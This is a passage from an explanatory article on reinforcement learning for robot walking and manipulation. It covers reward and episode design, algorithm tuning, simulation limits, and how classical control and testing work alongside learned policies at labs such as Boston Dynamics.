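Developers avoid many bad gaits by changing the rules of the task. Unlike HalfCheetah's episodes, those in Rudin's program end when the robot's body touches the ground, and Seo and colleagues end theirs when anything except the feet does, so a robot can't collect reward lying down. Seo and colleagues also discourage two-legged robots from learning a lopsided walk by training on mirrored copies of the experience. They keep the penalties small until the robots can stay up longer, which helps avoid the trap of GEP-PG's Mountain Car.

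Performance still varies between algorithms. When Seo and colleagues pushed the robots every one to three seconds, PPO struggled, while their versions of SAC and TD3 learned to walk in 15 minutes. An earlier version of their SAC was unstable until they changed several settings, including the limit on its exploration noise. The fast result therefore depended on a lot of tuning, which was practical because each trial took minutes.

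### Hands are harder than feet

Walking meets most of Irpan's conditions for success. Practice is nearly unlimited, and the reward gives feedback at every step. It also helps that a walking robot touches its surroundings mostly with its feet and that a simulator can measure its speed and posture exactly.

Manipulating objects is different because the outcome depends on many small contacts between fingers, object and table. Yin and colleagues write that reinforcement learning has been much less successful at manipulation than at walking. Adding more simulated robots eventually stops helping, because they all try much the same things and get stuck in the same local optima. People then have to supply rewards, demonstrations or training schedules made for each task.

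Their own solution is to vary where the episodes start, as Popov and colleagues did with the bricks. An episode may begin with the arm far from the object, the gripper beside it, the object already in the gripper, or the object almost in place. PPO then learned tasks such as screwing on a table leg, with the same hyperparameters and reward for every task. The reward combines terms for success, for bringing the gripper to the object and the object to its goal, and for smooth movement, with a penalty for unsafe states.

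In one task, the arm had to put a drawer into a cabinet. It never gripped the drawer firmly, and instead flipped it over repeatedly and then pushed it in. The method was odd, but the drawer ended up where it belonged, unlike the brick that Popov's agent tipped.

The method covers only rigid objects, and only tasks in which one object has to reach a known position. The trained policy relies on exact positions from the simulator, so a second policy has to learn to copy it using camera images. Yin and colleagues claim only "non-trivial success rates" on real robots, although their policies did better there than imitation learning.

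An accurate simulator may not exist for soft materials or for machines whose motors are hard to describe. Boston Dynamics reduced this problem partly by designing its Atlas robot to be easy to simulate. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute the small difference between the simulated and real Atlas partly to its having only two types of motor in its body. For many manipulation skills, the company relies instead on human demonstrations, including in its work with the Toyota Research Institute on Large Behavior Models.

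### What classical control still does

Learned policies usually run on top of classical control. ANYmal's policy outputs a target angle for each joint 50 times a second, and a simple classical formula turns the difference between the target and actual angles into a motor torque. The wheeled Atlas combined classical motor control with reinforcement learning for the whole body, according to an excerpt from The Robot Report in Slashdot's *Boston Dynamics Adds Wheels to Atlas Humanoid* (2026). On TOCABI, the reward encourages reference steps produced by a classical foot-placement rule named after Boston Dynamics' founder, Marc Raibert.

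Classical controllers need no training, and engineers can usually find out why one failed. Boston Dynamics describes its own as intuitive and easy to debug. Such controllers work well as long as the equations fit the robot and its surroundings, but they do badly where the ground is hard to observe or model, such as a greasy floor behind a raised edge. When a learned policy runs on top of a predictive controller, the controller's assumptions still limit the robot. Spot climbed boxes more than 70 centimetres high only when Boston Dynamics tried a controller that didn't assume a regular stepping rhythm.

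Nobody can check a neural network by reading it, so a learned policy needs far more testing. Before releasing Spot's learned policy, Boston Dynamics compared it with the old controller in hundreds of simulated situations that the old one handled well, to make sure the new policy did no worse in any of them. The company then ran the new policy for thousands of hours in simulation and on real robots.
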